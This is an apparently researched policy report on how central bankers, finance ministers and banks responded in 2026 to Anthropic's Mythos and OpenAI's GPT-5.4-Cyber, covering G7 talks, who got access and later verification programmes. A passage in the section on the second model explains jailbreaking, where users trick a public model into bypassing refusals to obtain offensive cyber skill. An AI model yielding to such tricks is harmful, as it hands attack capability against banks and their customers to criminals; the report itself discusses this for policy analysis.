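Some regulators in Washington told the Financial Times they doubted that governments would coordinate at all, because relations between the major powers were too tense and the war in the Middle East was making them worse. Bailey's own organisation, the FSB, had mostly left cyber risk to others because some members did not want to reveal their weaknesses to a group that includes China, Bloomberg reported. The work had therefore passed to smaller groups such as the G7, whose finance chiefs discussed the need for an international institutional framework that week.

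Allies disagreed too. A 19 April editorial in The Irish Times (2026) argued against self-regulation and called AI regulation a wedge issue between the United States and the EU. European officials complained to Bloomberg of an "every man for himself" attitude in international finance.

This objection is strong against a worldwide agreement but weaker against a smaller first step. The United States could have set binding rules for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies delegates were discussing, without asking any other government, because both are American. Those rules would not have covered Chinese developers, whose open models Clark expected within 18 months, but they would have given banks time to make repairs. Other countries would have depended on American rules in the meantime.

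Policymakers were also reluctant to hold back a technology that could bring large economic benefits. Banks encouraged this view. "AI is our friend," said Ted Pick, head of Morgan Stanley, which was already testing Mythos. There is also a security argument for using AI, and Angeloni (2026), in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, wants supervisors to treat it as both a risk to the whole system and a means of defence.

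These are good arguments against banning models like Mythos, but Lagarde had not proposed a ban, and she had said the technology could be really good. Even some American advocates of light regulation accepted the need for some rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) appeared the day after the meetings closed. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might be the best place for large cybersecurity projects that bring companies and governments together. Such a body would organise repairs, though, and Anthropic did not mention letting it stop a release.

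A more basic doubt was about the size of the threat. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," an executive at a big European bank told the Financial Times. "But it is too early to know." This uncertainty is a sensible reason to wait before restricting models, but it is also a reason for rules that would let supervisors test them.

### Other central bankers

Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, came closest to Lagarde's view during the week. He told reporters on 17 April that he didn't think anybody knew the full implications of Mythos yet, according to CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026). He said discussions about what it meant for the financial system were at an early stage, and that he had spoken to Jerome Powell about the American approach. He did not regard Mythos as a one-off, and wanted companies and policymakers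 to work out how to manage such models "on an ongoing basis". He emphasised planning and strong cybersecurity, which central banks can press for without new powers over AI developers.

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said on 16 April that the ability of AI tools to find and exploit flaws had "moved a lot faster than many expected". This is relevant to Bailey's question because regulators who wait for the right moment need to recognise it in time.

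François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Bank of France, did not raise the subject in his speech at the Atlantic Council on 15 April. Villeroy de Galhau (2026), *One year on*, is about the partnership between Europe and the United States. It lists private credit, government debt, crypto assets and high AI-related valuations as new faultlines in the financial system. The concern about valuations is that investors are overpaying for AI companies, not that AI models could harm a bank's computers. The speech otherwise mentions AI as a priority for European investment, alongside energy and defence. The Atlantic Council's transcript shows that neither the moderator nor the audience asked him about Mythos, although it was a major topic in Washington, France held the G7 presidency, and the G7's finance chiefs were discussing AI governance that same day. He may have said more in private.

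Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, spoke in Rome on 21 April, three days after the meetings closed. He called Mythos a "double-edged sword" and said the authorities must prevent its misuse, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026). He also wanted all relevant institutions to have access, so that the few companies already using it did not gain an unfair advantage (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Wider access would make misuse harder to prevent, because the model could leak from any additional user. A framework that met both demands would have to define which institutions qualify and what security they need before receiving the model.

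## Finance ministers and the closed meetings: the G7, the early-warning session and the Group of Thirty

Most of the meetings where ministers and governors discussed Mythos were closed to reporters, so what happened has to be pieced together from official statements, participants' remarks outside the meetings and anonymous sources. Three accounts from officials and one leak cover the G7 meeting, and only the leak mentions AI.

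### The G7 meeting of 15 April

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met on Wednesday 15 April, although the French statement is dated 16 April. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, and Villeroy de Galhau hosted the meeting. The French Finance Ministry also lists Georgieva, World Bank president Ajay Banga and Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, as participants. Bailey attended as chair of the FSB, and Ukraine's finance minister joined for the part about his country.

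The French ministry lists three subjects for the G7 meeting: the economic cost of the war in the Middle East, supplies of critical minerals and support for Ukraine. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, talked to reporters afterwards about reopening the Strait of Hormuz and oil supplies for Asia. She said many central bank governors were waiting before changing interest rates. Jiji Press' *G-7 Finance Chiefs Seek to De-Escalate Middle East Tensions* (2026) reports that the group adopted no joint statement. In July, Ikeda, Yasuda and colleagues (2026), officials at Japan's finance ministry, described the meeting in the ministry's magazine. They listed the same three subjects and did not mention AI.

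Two people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that participants had discussed the need for an international institutional framework to oversee AI governance, because no country could deal alone with the risks from Mythos. One of them said there was support for exploring the idea, but that the way forward was unclear.

The leak is credible. The French statement covers the "three major priorities" of France's presidency, so it could easily omit a subject that came up but wasn't on the agenda. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, told Bloomberg on the day of the meeting that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts. Bailey and Georgieva, who had both already warned publicly about cyber risk, attended. Probably somebody raised AI, others agreed that it needed international work, and nobody had a proposal ready.

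Bloomberg's sources did not say which country suggested the framework or what kind of institution it would be. It could have meant a committee of officials who compare notes every few months, which finance ministries could set up themselves, or an agency with the right to test models before release, which would need new laws and American consent. "Support for exploring" the framework did not commit anyone to creating either one.

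American interest was uncertain too. Some visiting finance officials complained privately that Bessent had paid too little attention to the G7 and G20 talks during a worldwide energy crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Finance Chiefs Get Short Shrift From Bessent's Other Priorities* (2026). They may not have had AI in mind, but a framework for models like Mythos would depend heavily on American support.

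### Svantesson's early-warning meeting

On Thursday 16 April, Elisabeth Svantesson, Sweden's finance minister, told Bloomberg that AI would be a topic at "an early-warning meeting" with central bankers and ministers later that day. She probably meant the presentation of the IMF's Early Warning Exercise, though that name does not appear in Bloomberg's report.

The exercise is a twice-yearly study by the IMF and the FSB of tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. The G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, asked for it in 2008. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains the method. Staff look beyond the Fund's main forecasts for weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis of the whole system. They use market information and consult investors and academics, then identify policies that would reduce the risk, including ones that countries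 would have to carry out together. The IMF tends to lead on economic and government-debt risks and the FSB on regulation. Neither tries to predict when a crisis will come.

The Fund doesn't publish the results the way it publishes the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's work, describes the exercise as meant for "a restricted audience of senior policymakers". According to the IMF's *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010), policymakers hear the findings at the IMFC. That fits Svantesson's description, since the IMFC began its two-day meeting on 16 April.

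The IMFC's other closed session for ministers, a breakfast at 7.30 the next morning, does not fit. Bessent used it for a very detailed presentation on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Katayama described the session that afternoon in the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

If Svantesson did mean the Early Warning Exercise, the staff's analysis may have contained little about Mythos. The IMF's Executive Board and the FSB discuss the findings before ministers see them, so the staff had probably done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Any discussion of the model more likely came from the ministers and governors.

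Finance ministers may also associate AI with risks other than cyberattacks. Eelco Heinen of the Netherlands told his parliament in May that the opportunities and risks of AI had received a lot of attention in Washington. In his report, *Verslag van de Voorjaarsvergadering 2026 van het IMF en de ministeriële vergaderingen* (2026), he gives overvalued financial markets and the close ties between technology companies as examples of the risks, and doesn't mention Mythos or cybersecurity. But Svantesson listed cyber threats among the week's main themes, alongside uncertainty and the war waged by the United States and Israel, so the session may well have covered both kinds of risk.

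Svantesson told Bloomberg what she planned to say at the meeting: "AI is fantastic but unpredictable leadership together with AI is dangerous." Her point was more about politicians than software. Lagarde had worried about Mythos falling into the wrong hands, and Svantesson was also worried about governments. There is no public record of whether she delivered the message or how anyone replied.

### The Group of Thirty

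The evidence is weakest for the Group of Thirty (G30). The IMF's programme lists a lecture at the Fund's headquarters on Friday 17 April, from 3 pm to 4.15 pm. The IMF's *Group of 30 Lecture* (2026) names Raghuram Rajan, who chairs the G30, and Klaas Knot, a former president of the Dutch central bank. Knot chaired the FSB until June 2025, so he knew how international bodies handle financial risks. The entry gives no subject and does not mention AI.

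The lecture was probably about the risks from nonbanks, the investment funds, insurers and other firms that lend and invest without being banks. The G30 had published a study of them eight days earlier. Knot led the work with Agustín Carstens, a former head of the Bank for International Settlements, and Bailey was in the working group. The Group of Thirty's *New G30 report "Nonbank Financial Intermediation and Financial Stability"* (2026) puts nonbank assets at $260 trillion at the end of 2024 and calls for urgent action to limit borrowing and prepare emergency lending. The announcement contains nothing about AI or cyberattacks.

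Rajan, Knot or someone in the audience may still have brought up Mythos, but the main Financial Times and Bloomberg reports from Washington quote neither man and do not mention a G30 session. It is unclear from the public record whether the G30 discussed Mythos at the lecture, in a private meeting or at all. Private conversations about the model are plausible because Bailey is one of the group's contributors, but there is no basis for attributing a view on it to the group.

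### The Willard Hotel

The Institute of International Finance gathered senior officials and executives at the Willard Hotel that week. Bloomberg reported, without naming anyone, that people there were asking whether Mythos could lead to mass theft from bank accounts, a halt in international payments or a collapse of trust in the financial system. They also asked whether it resembled the threat from quantum computing or whether regulators needed a new plan.

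Large-scale theft would be the hardest of these disasters to cause, because an attacker has to get into a bank's systems, move the money and keep it out of reach after the bank notices. Stopping payments can be easier, because crashing one important machine may be enough. The OpenBSD flaw in Anthropic's announcement allowed an attacker to crash a machine. Destroying trust could be easier still, because customers might only have to believe that a bank's records were wrong. A supervisor who prepared only for theft would overlook these easier attacks.

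The comparison with quantum computing is useful mainly for the differences. A powerful enough quantum computer could break some of the encryption that protects payments. Regulators have studied that threat for years and know broadly which kinds of encryption banks would have to replace, so banks can schedule the work years ahead. With Mythos, a bank could not schedule repairs in the same way, because it did not know which of its programs contained the dangerous flaw until somebody found it. An accurate list of the software each system uses would help with either problem.

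Some bankers spoke openly elsewhere. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, told the BBC that the model was "serious enough that people have to worry" and that banks had to understand the weaknesses and fix them quickly, according to MyJoyOnline.

### What ministers and governors said in public

Champagne told the BBC that Mythos was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers" and contrasted it with the closed Strait of Hormuz. He said of the strait that "we know where it is and we know how large it is", whereas Mythos was "the unknown, unknown".

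He was exaggerating a little. An unknown unknown is usually something nobody has thought to ask about, and officials had already thought of this risk. They knew that banks' software contained undiscovered flaws and that a model could now find them faster, but not where the flaws were or when attackers would have similar tools.

His comparison still describes a finance minister's difficulty well. Ministers could follow the effects of the strait's closure hour by hour in oil prices. The IMF had also projected how the war might affect world growth in 2026. Heinen told the Dutch parliament that the IMF put growth at 3.1% in its reference scenario, 2.5% in an adverse one and 2% in a severe one. A minister can plan a budget around those figures. None of the officials quoted on Mythos that week estimated the damage it might cause, and there was no market price to watch.

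Champagne wanted "safeguards" and a "process" to protect the financial system, but didn't say what they would contain. By 17 April he was calling Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for and react to new technologies, according to CFJC Today. Canada could start from the central bank's group on the financial sector's resilience, where it had held its talks with bank executives on 10 April. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was also meeting Anthropic that week.

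Champagne told the BBC that the IMF meeting had discussed Mythos "extensively". Macklem, Canada's central bank governor, was more cautious and told reporters there had been a fair amount of discussion. Theirs are the best accounts of the private talks from named witnesses, and they agree that the subject came up often. Both men are Canadian and had been working on Mythos at home, so they may have been in more of those conversations than most delegates.

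Bessent was the most confident, telling CNBC on 15 April that "everyone is now on board, rowing in the same direction to build up resiliency". Bloomberg placed the remark next to its account of his meeting with Wall Street leaders, and "everyone" most likely meant the American banks. It could hardly have meant the foreign delegations, since several European officials told Bloomberg they would spend the week encouraging their American counterparts to share what they could. The urgency of Bessent's meeting had also helped to alarm officials abroad.

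There is little sign that Bessent used the international meetings to spread the warning he had given at home. According to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), he used his written statement to the IMFC to ask the Fund to stop working on climate, international development and social issues and return to its core mandate. Financial stability is part of that mandate, so his demand left room for work on cyber risk. He also met Katayama for about 20 minutes on 15 April. Ikeda and colleagues say the two discussed critical minerals and the war's effect on oil and currency markets. He may have discussed Mythos in conversations that nobody has described.

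Williams of the New York Fed sounded less settled than Bessent when he remarked a day later on how fast AI tools had advanced. His bank is at the centre of the dollar system and helps monitor its stability, so he would soon have to deal with the effects of a successful attack on large banks. His remark was about AI tools in general and applied to defenders as well as attackers.

### Ministers from Asia, Africa and Latin America

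Katayama is the clearest example of a minister from outside Europe and North America taking up Mythos, mainly after she returned home. On 17 April she told reporters in Washington that she had held ten bilateral meetings and attended nine international ones in three days. The part of that press conference that Japan's Financial Services Agency published in English is about stablecoins. She said Japan's three largest banks were likely to issue their own by 2027, and that she wanted consistent international rules for stablecoins.

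Five days later, in Tokyo, a reporter asked her about plans to meet the big banks over Mythos. She answered that there was "no reason to deny it", as Japan's Financial Services Agency recorded on 22 April. On 24 April she met Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan, and the heads of the Japanese stock exchange group and the three banks. Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that they approved a plan for a joint working group of officials and the financial industry on the risks from Mythos and similar models. Japan thus went from no recorded public comment to a planned working group within about a week of the spring meetings. Katayama has not said whether anything she heard in Washington prompted the plan.

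Other official statements focused on subjects other than Mythos. China's central bank named climate change, energy shocks and food security as major challenges in its statement to the IMFC. The Group of Twenty-Four, which represents emerging and developing economies including India, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, emphasised the damage from the war, according to Bretton Woods Project's *G24 communiqué analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). No minister from Africa or Latin America appears in the main press reports on Mythos from that week, though some may have spoken to their national press or raised it in private.

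They had good reasons to put other subjects first. A government that cannot pay for fuel or fertiliser has a more urgent problem than a model it has never seen. But their banks were exposed too, and as countries outside the G7 they had fewer chances to hear from those that knew more.

The G20 would have been the obvious place to include them. It met on 16 April under the presidency of the United States, which had refused to accredit South Africa. Economic growth and trade imbalances were on the agenda. Bretton Woods Project's *G20 ministerial positions analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with no communiqué and without the usual press conference. Four days later the US Treasury issued a short summary, *Chair's Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026), which deals with the war, food and fertiliser but does not mention AI.

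### Why the G7 handles cyber risk

The FSB is nominally the body that deals with threats to the world's banks. According to Bloomberg, however, the work falls largely to the G7 because some FSB members are reluctant to be open in front of countries like China. Their reluctance is easy to understand, because information that helps supervisors manage cyber risk can often help attackers too. Suppose a supervisor discovers that four of its largest banks depend on the same payment software, which has a serious flaw that will take two months to repair. Other supervisors would want to know at once, because their banks may run the same software, but a hostile government that learned of the flaw would have two months to exploit it. Officials in Washington were already worried that the war had increased the threat of hacking by states.

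Information about most other risks the FSB handles is less sensitive to share. A regulator that tells its counterparts its banks have lent too much to property developers may embarrass itself or unsettle markets, but it doesn't show anyone how to break into the banks' systems.

The G7's Cyber Expert Group advises finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity policy for the financial system. Seven months before the spring meetings, the group warned in its statement on AI and cybersecurity (2025) that criminals and other hostile actors could use AI to make attacks more frequent and more damaging. It encouraged governments to follow developments, work with industry and universities, and deal with new risks early. But it said it was not issuing guidance or setting regulatory expectations, which left each country to decide how to respond.

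A small group of allies can speak more frankly, but attacks on banks from outside the group can still harm its members. The 2023 ransomware attack on the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China showed that a weakness in a Chinese bank can cause problems in the United States. The G7 is badly placed to hear about the next such weakness, whether in a bank from China, India, Brazil or Singapore. Even Sweden has no seat of its own in the G7, so Svantesson had to rely on wider meetings like the early-warning session. If that session was the IMF's exercise, Chinese officials may have been in the audience, and nobody would have wanted to describe an unrepaired flaw in front of them.

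Much of what supervisors need to share is not secret, however. A common form for reporting attacks, a target for how fast banks should install software fixes or the lessons of a crisis drill would help an attacker very little. The FSB could send these to all its members while the G7 kept the details of particular flaws and banks to itself. Bailey was well placed to connect the two groups because he attended the G7 meeting as the FSB's chair.

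The G7 can also invite others. On 17 April Katayama, Lescure and Banga hosted a meeting on critical minerals for the G7, development banks and emerging economies, as Ikeda and colleagues describe. The officials' accounts mention no similar meeting on cyber risk that week. One would have been harder to arrange, because countries can discuss weaknesses in their banks' defences less freely than their mineral supplies.

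Keeping the discussion among allies also did not resolve the Europeans' main concern, that the Americans knew more than they did. China's absence gave Bessent one less reason to withhold information, but it didn't oblige him to share any. On 12 May Katayama told Bessent in Tokyo that allies should respond together to the cyber threats from AI, and he agreed, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency. A week later the G7's finance chiefs met in Paris and agreed to exchange more information among their experts and to identify good practice, citing Mythos as a reason. Katayama announced this in the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama, Minister of Finance* (2026). The agreement fell well short of the institutional framework Bloomberg's sources had described in April, and it left open whether the experts could test the model themselves.

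## Who could use Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber

During the spring meetings, a bank's chance of testing Mythos depended heavily on its home country. Large American banks were already running the model on their systems. Most of the European regulators and bankers who spoke to the Financial Times in Washington knew it only from other people's descriptions. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber that same week and chose its users differently, but the banks it named were also American.

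### Who had Mythos in April

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's named partners. Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start, a source told Reuters, whose report Cyprus Mail published as *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026).

The Irish Times reported comments from other banks during the week. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Robin Vince, who runs BNY, said his bank was testing it. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, who had called AI a friend, said the bank was looking for parts of its infrastructure that Mythos could help it improve. Gonzalo Luchetti, Citigroup's chief financial officer, said the bank was approaching the breakthrough with the "degree of urgency that it requires".

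Dimon's remark is the most informative for outsiders, because his bank was a launch partner and the model had evidently found flaws. But he did not say whether they were in JPMorgan's own programs or in software it buys, or how serious they were. Banks have good reason to keep such details private until they finish the repairs.

Access to Mythos within the American government was uneven. A week after Bessent had warned the banks about the model, the Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access so it could start looking for flaws, Bloomberg reported. The National Security Agency was already testing Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards.

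Two senior executives based in Europe, one at a big bank and one at a large financial infrastructure group, told the Financial Times that they had not yet been able to test Mythos. The banker was talking to Anthropic about getting "a look at this model". An American who leads a European bank told Bloomberg to expect only a briefing. A bank can learn from a briefing what kinds of flaw the model finds, but not whether its own payment software contains them.

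François-Louis Michaud of the European Banking Authority was in a similar position. Asked about the authority's response, he said it was "contemplating what is the right answer". He and other European regulators said they had worked on cyber threats to banks for years, and that those threats had intensified after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That experience helped them prepare, but they could not predict from it what Mythos would find in European banks.

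Britain was slightly better off because its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

### OpenAI's model

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on Tuesday 14 April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The Financial Times dated the announcement to Thursday, probably because OpenAI published a second post that day, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which named the first organisations to join its access programme. The phrases the newspaper quoted about the model come from Tuesday's post.

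OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, a general model it already offered widely. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular kind of work. GPT-5.4-Cyber differed from GPT-5.4 in two main ways.

GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer requests because OpenAI had lowered its "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. AI companies train their models to turn down requests that look dangerous, and security work often does. A bank's engineer who wants a working exploit to prove that a flaw is worth fixing may type much the same request as a criminal.

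GPT-5.4-Cyber could also do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its binary code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into binary code. Software companies often sell only the binary. With GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security team could search a program for flaws or hidden malware without seeing its source code. This would be equally valuable to a bank that runs software from dozens of suppliers and to someone attacking the bank. Mythos had similar uses, since Anthropic expected its partners to test binaries with it.

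OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber included no test results for the model, while Anthropic had published exploit counts and worked examples for Mythos. OpenAI had rated the ordinary GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability under its own safety framework, but an official reading both companies' announcements could not tell whether GPT-5.4-Cyber was as capable as Mythos.

Users got GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI had started in February. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) explains that individuals first proved their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Approved customers could then use existing models with fewer interruptions to security work. Customers willing to provide further proof that they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI first offered it to a limited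 group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, while expanding the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI warned that it might restrict the model where it could not see how people were using it, especially under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests. A bank might well want that arrangement so that no outside company holds copies of its code, but OpenAI needs those records to notice misuse.

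The list of organisations that OpenAI published on 16 April included seven American banks: Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. It included no European banks. OpenAI did not say which of the listed organisations had GPT-5.4-Cyber and which had only joined the programme, but it said it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for testing.

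The following week OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defenders from across the US government. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand that includes no EU country.

| In April 2026 | Mythos | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
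|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | General model, with cyber skill as a by-product | GPT-5.4 tuned for security work |
| Version for the public | None | GPT-5.4, with safeguards |
| Route to access | Selection by Anthropic | Application, with identity checks |
| Banks the company named | JPMorgan Chase | Seven American banks, in the wider programme |

OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to use clear criteria and automated checks to determine who could use its strongest tools. This would be fairer to small banks unknown to AI companies. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and could reject applicants, so, as with Mythos, a private company decided who got access.

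OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for the general public to use GPT-5.4, but Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted for Mythos. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus for this purpose on the Thursday of the meetings.

### What the second model changed

After OpenAI's announcement on 14 April, officials had two companies to watch, each with its own rules. They could no longer hope that Anthropic's caution alone would keep the problem manageable. Even if governments had persuaded Anthropic to hold Mythos back for another year, that would not have restricted OpenAI's next release. An applicant rejected by one company could also try the other.

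At least some of GPT-5.4-Cyber's skill was already in the ordinary GPT-5.4, where refusals kept the public from using it for attacks. Users sometimes jailbreak a model, meaning they trick it into answering requests it should refuse. Anyone who did this to GPT-5.4 could use that skill without OpenAI's approval. Regulators therefore had to ask how well the safeguards on public models worked, as well as who was approved to use the restricted ones.

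OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber was weaker evidence that Mythos's abilities had spread than the AI Security Institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 later in April. OpenAI had published no results showing that GPT-5.4-Cyber had those abilities. It had also restricted who could use the model, as Anthropic had with Mythos, so it was hardly the careless rival that officials feared.

GPT-5.4-Cyber seems to have played very little part in the week's discussions. The Financial Times gave it one paragraph near the end of its report, and Bloomberg did not mention it in its long account of officials' worries about Mythos. Neither quoted a minister, central banker or regulator talking about it. Georgieva gave her television interview two days before the model's announcement, and Lagarde and Bailey made their best-known remarks on the day of the announcement.

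The officials had independently reached much the same conclusion. Bloomberg reported that they and the bankers knew that a company in a more hostile country could probably build such a model too and would not warn Wall Street first. Meanwhile, OpenAI, a rival based in San Francisco, was signing up many of the same banks.

### The case for and against wider access

Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said on 20 April that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos, "but I also think it’s right that access is limited for now". techpartner.news reported his remarks in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His support for the limits carries some weight because German banks stood to gain from wider access.

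The main argument for widening access is that defenders can only repair the flaws they know about. A large bank runs software that its own staff wrote, some of it decades ago, and outsiders who have never seen the code cannot scan it. The bank's engineers also know how its systems connect, so they know which minor flaws an attacker might combine. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations outside the programme presumably had many such flaws too.

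But every new user adds accounts that a criminal could steal or a dishonest employee could misuse. Partners used Mythos on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so a careless bank could not lose a copy of the model. An intruder with a stolen login could use it only until somebody noticed and closed the account. A leaked list of a bank's unrepaired flaws could be harder to contain, because nobody can take it back. Even the first, small release may have been less secure than intended. FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’* reports that Bloomberg raised doubts about its security.

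Finding more flaws also helps only if somebody repairs them. Anthropic said in June that the hardest part of the work had become checking, reporting and fixing what the model found. If ten banks scan the same commercial program, its maker may receive ten reports of one flaw. Giving the model to the maker first avoids this, and the repair then goes to every customer, including European banks without access to the model. This is a good argument for Anthropic's early focus on software companies, but that focus doesn't help with programs that a bank wrote itself or bought from a small local supplier that Anthropic has not invited.

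Restricting access also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected this to happen within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced defensive tools. But it had not built safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to everyone, and as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

These arguments are strong reasons not to give Mythos to the general public in April, but much weaker reasons not to give it to Europe's largest banks and payment systems under the same conditions as JPMorgan. The programme already had about 50 members, and adding a few dozen more institutions, with named users and monitored accounts, would have added a modest risk. The Europeans' complaint was therefore reasonable, although Anthropic was right to be cautious.

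### How long the Europeans waited

Shortly after the meetings, three people familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters that European banks would get Mythos soon. One thought it could take days, and another days or weeks, because of the security checks on new users, but it took much longer.

In early May Lagarde said that the ECB was studying how to defend against attacks using Mythos, and that not having the model put it at a disadvantage. Japan's three largest banks were likely to get access, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said in an interview on 13 May that lack of access was no excuse for banks to do nothing (ECB, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint*, 2026). Anthropic agreed that month to brief the FSB, but the briefing still left European banks without the model, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs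 FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). They were still waiting for it at the end of May (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026).

Elderson was right that banks could do a lot without Mythos, such as installing patches faster. But a bank without access had to guess which flaws to fix first, because it couldn't use Mythos to find its worst ones.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had largely missed. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. ENISA can advise European authorities, but it does not supervise banks. By then, organisations had spent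 two months lobbying Anthropic for the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

By 12 June Anthropic had launched two new models: Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use. That day the American government imposed export controls on both, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

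The episode changed the European complaint. In April, Europeans could blame Anthropic for choosing mostly American partners. By the end of June, it was clear that the US government could also cut them off without notice from a model Anthropic was willing to provide.

British banks were still waiting for Mythos in July, three months after White had promised access within a week. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the few banks in Britain with Mythos were mainly the local operations of American lenders. The big British banks had no date for access. Anthropic said it had started to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating with the government on wider access. Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking, concluded that Britain needed to build its own AI models and form ties with companies in countries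 such as France and China.

### The terms in December 2026

Anthropic has since replaced selection by invitation with a system much closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described its initial plan to offer Mythos 5 through existing security products. On 6 October the company opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply. The programme now covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.

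Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and checking whether flaws are real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. It allows up to 75 users and requires background checks and tighter control of devices. The target for a decision is two weeks, though heavy demand has caused delays.
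- Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers high-risk tests of critical systems, including the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

A typical bank's security team would probably need only the first level, and a bank with its own attack testers could apply for the second. The third matters most to payment system operators. A European operator would need to pass a review involving the American government to test its system at that level, so Washington still has influence over the most sensitive work.

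Anthropic can also refuse an applicant because of where the applicant operates. In October Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access to them. It said it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad.

In April Anthropic set the price of the original Mythos model at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, payable once a partner's free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, though some customers who were already exempt can remain so. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they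 control, which may suit banks that do not want an American company to hold details of their weaknesses.

A European bank can therefore apply for Mythos 5.2, which it could not do in April. Public reports do not make clear how many banks have gained access, or whether the ECB or the European Banking Authority has obtained the model for its own tests.

Banks without approval can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. They can use it to review their own code and repair known flaws. It is less useful for proving that a flaw is exploitable, because the safeguards pass many cybersecurity requests to weaker models, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains.

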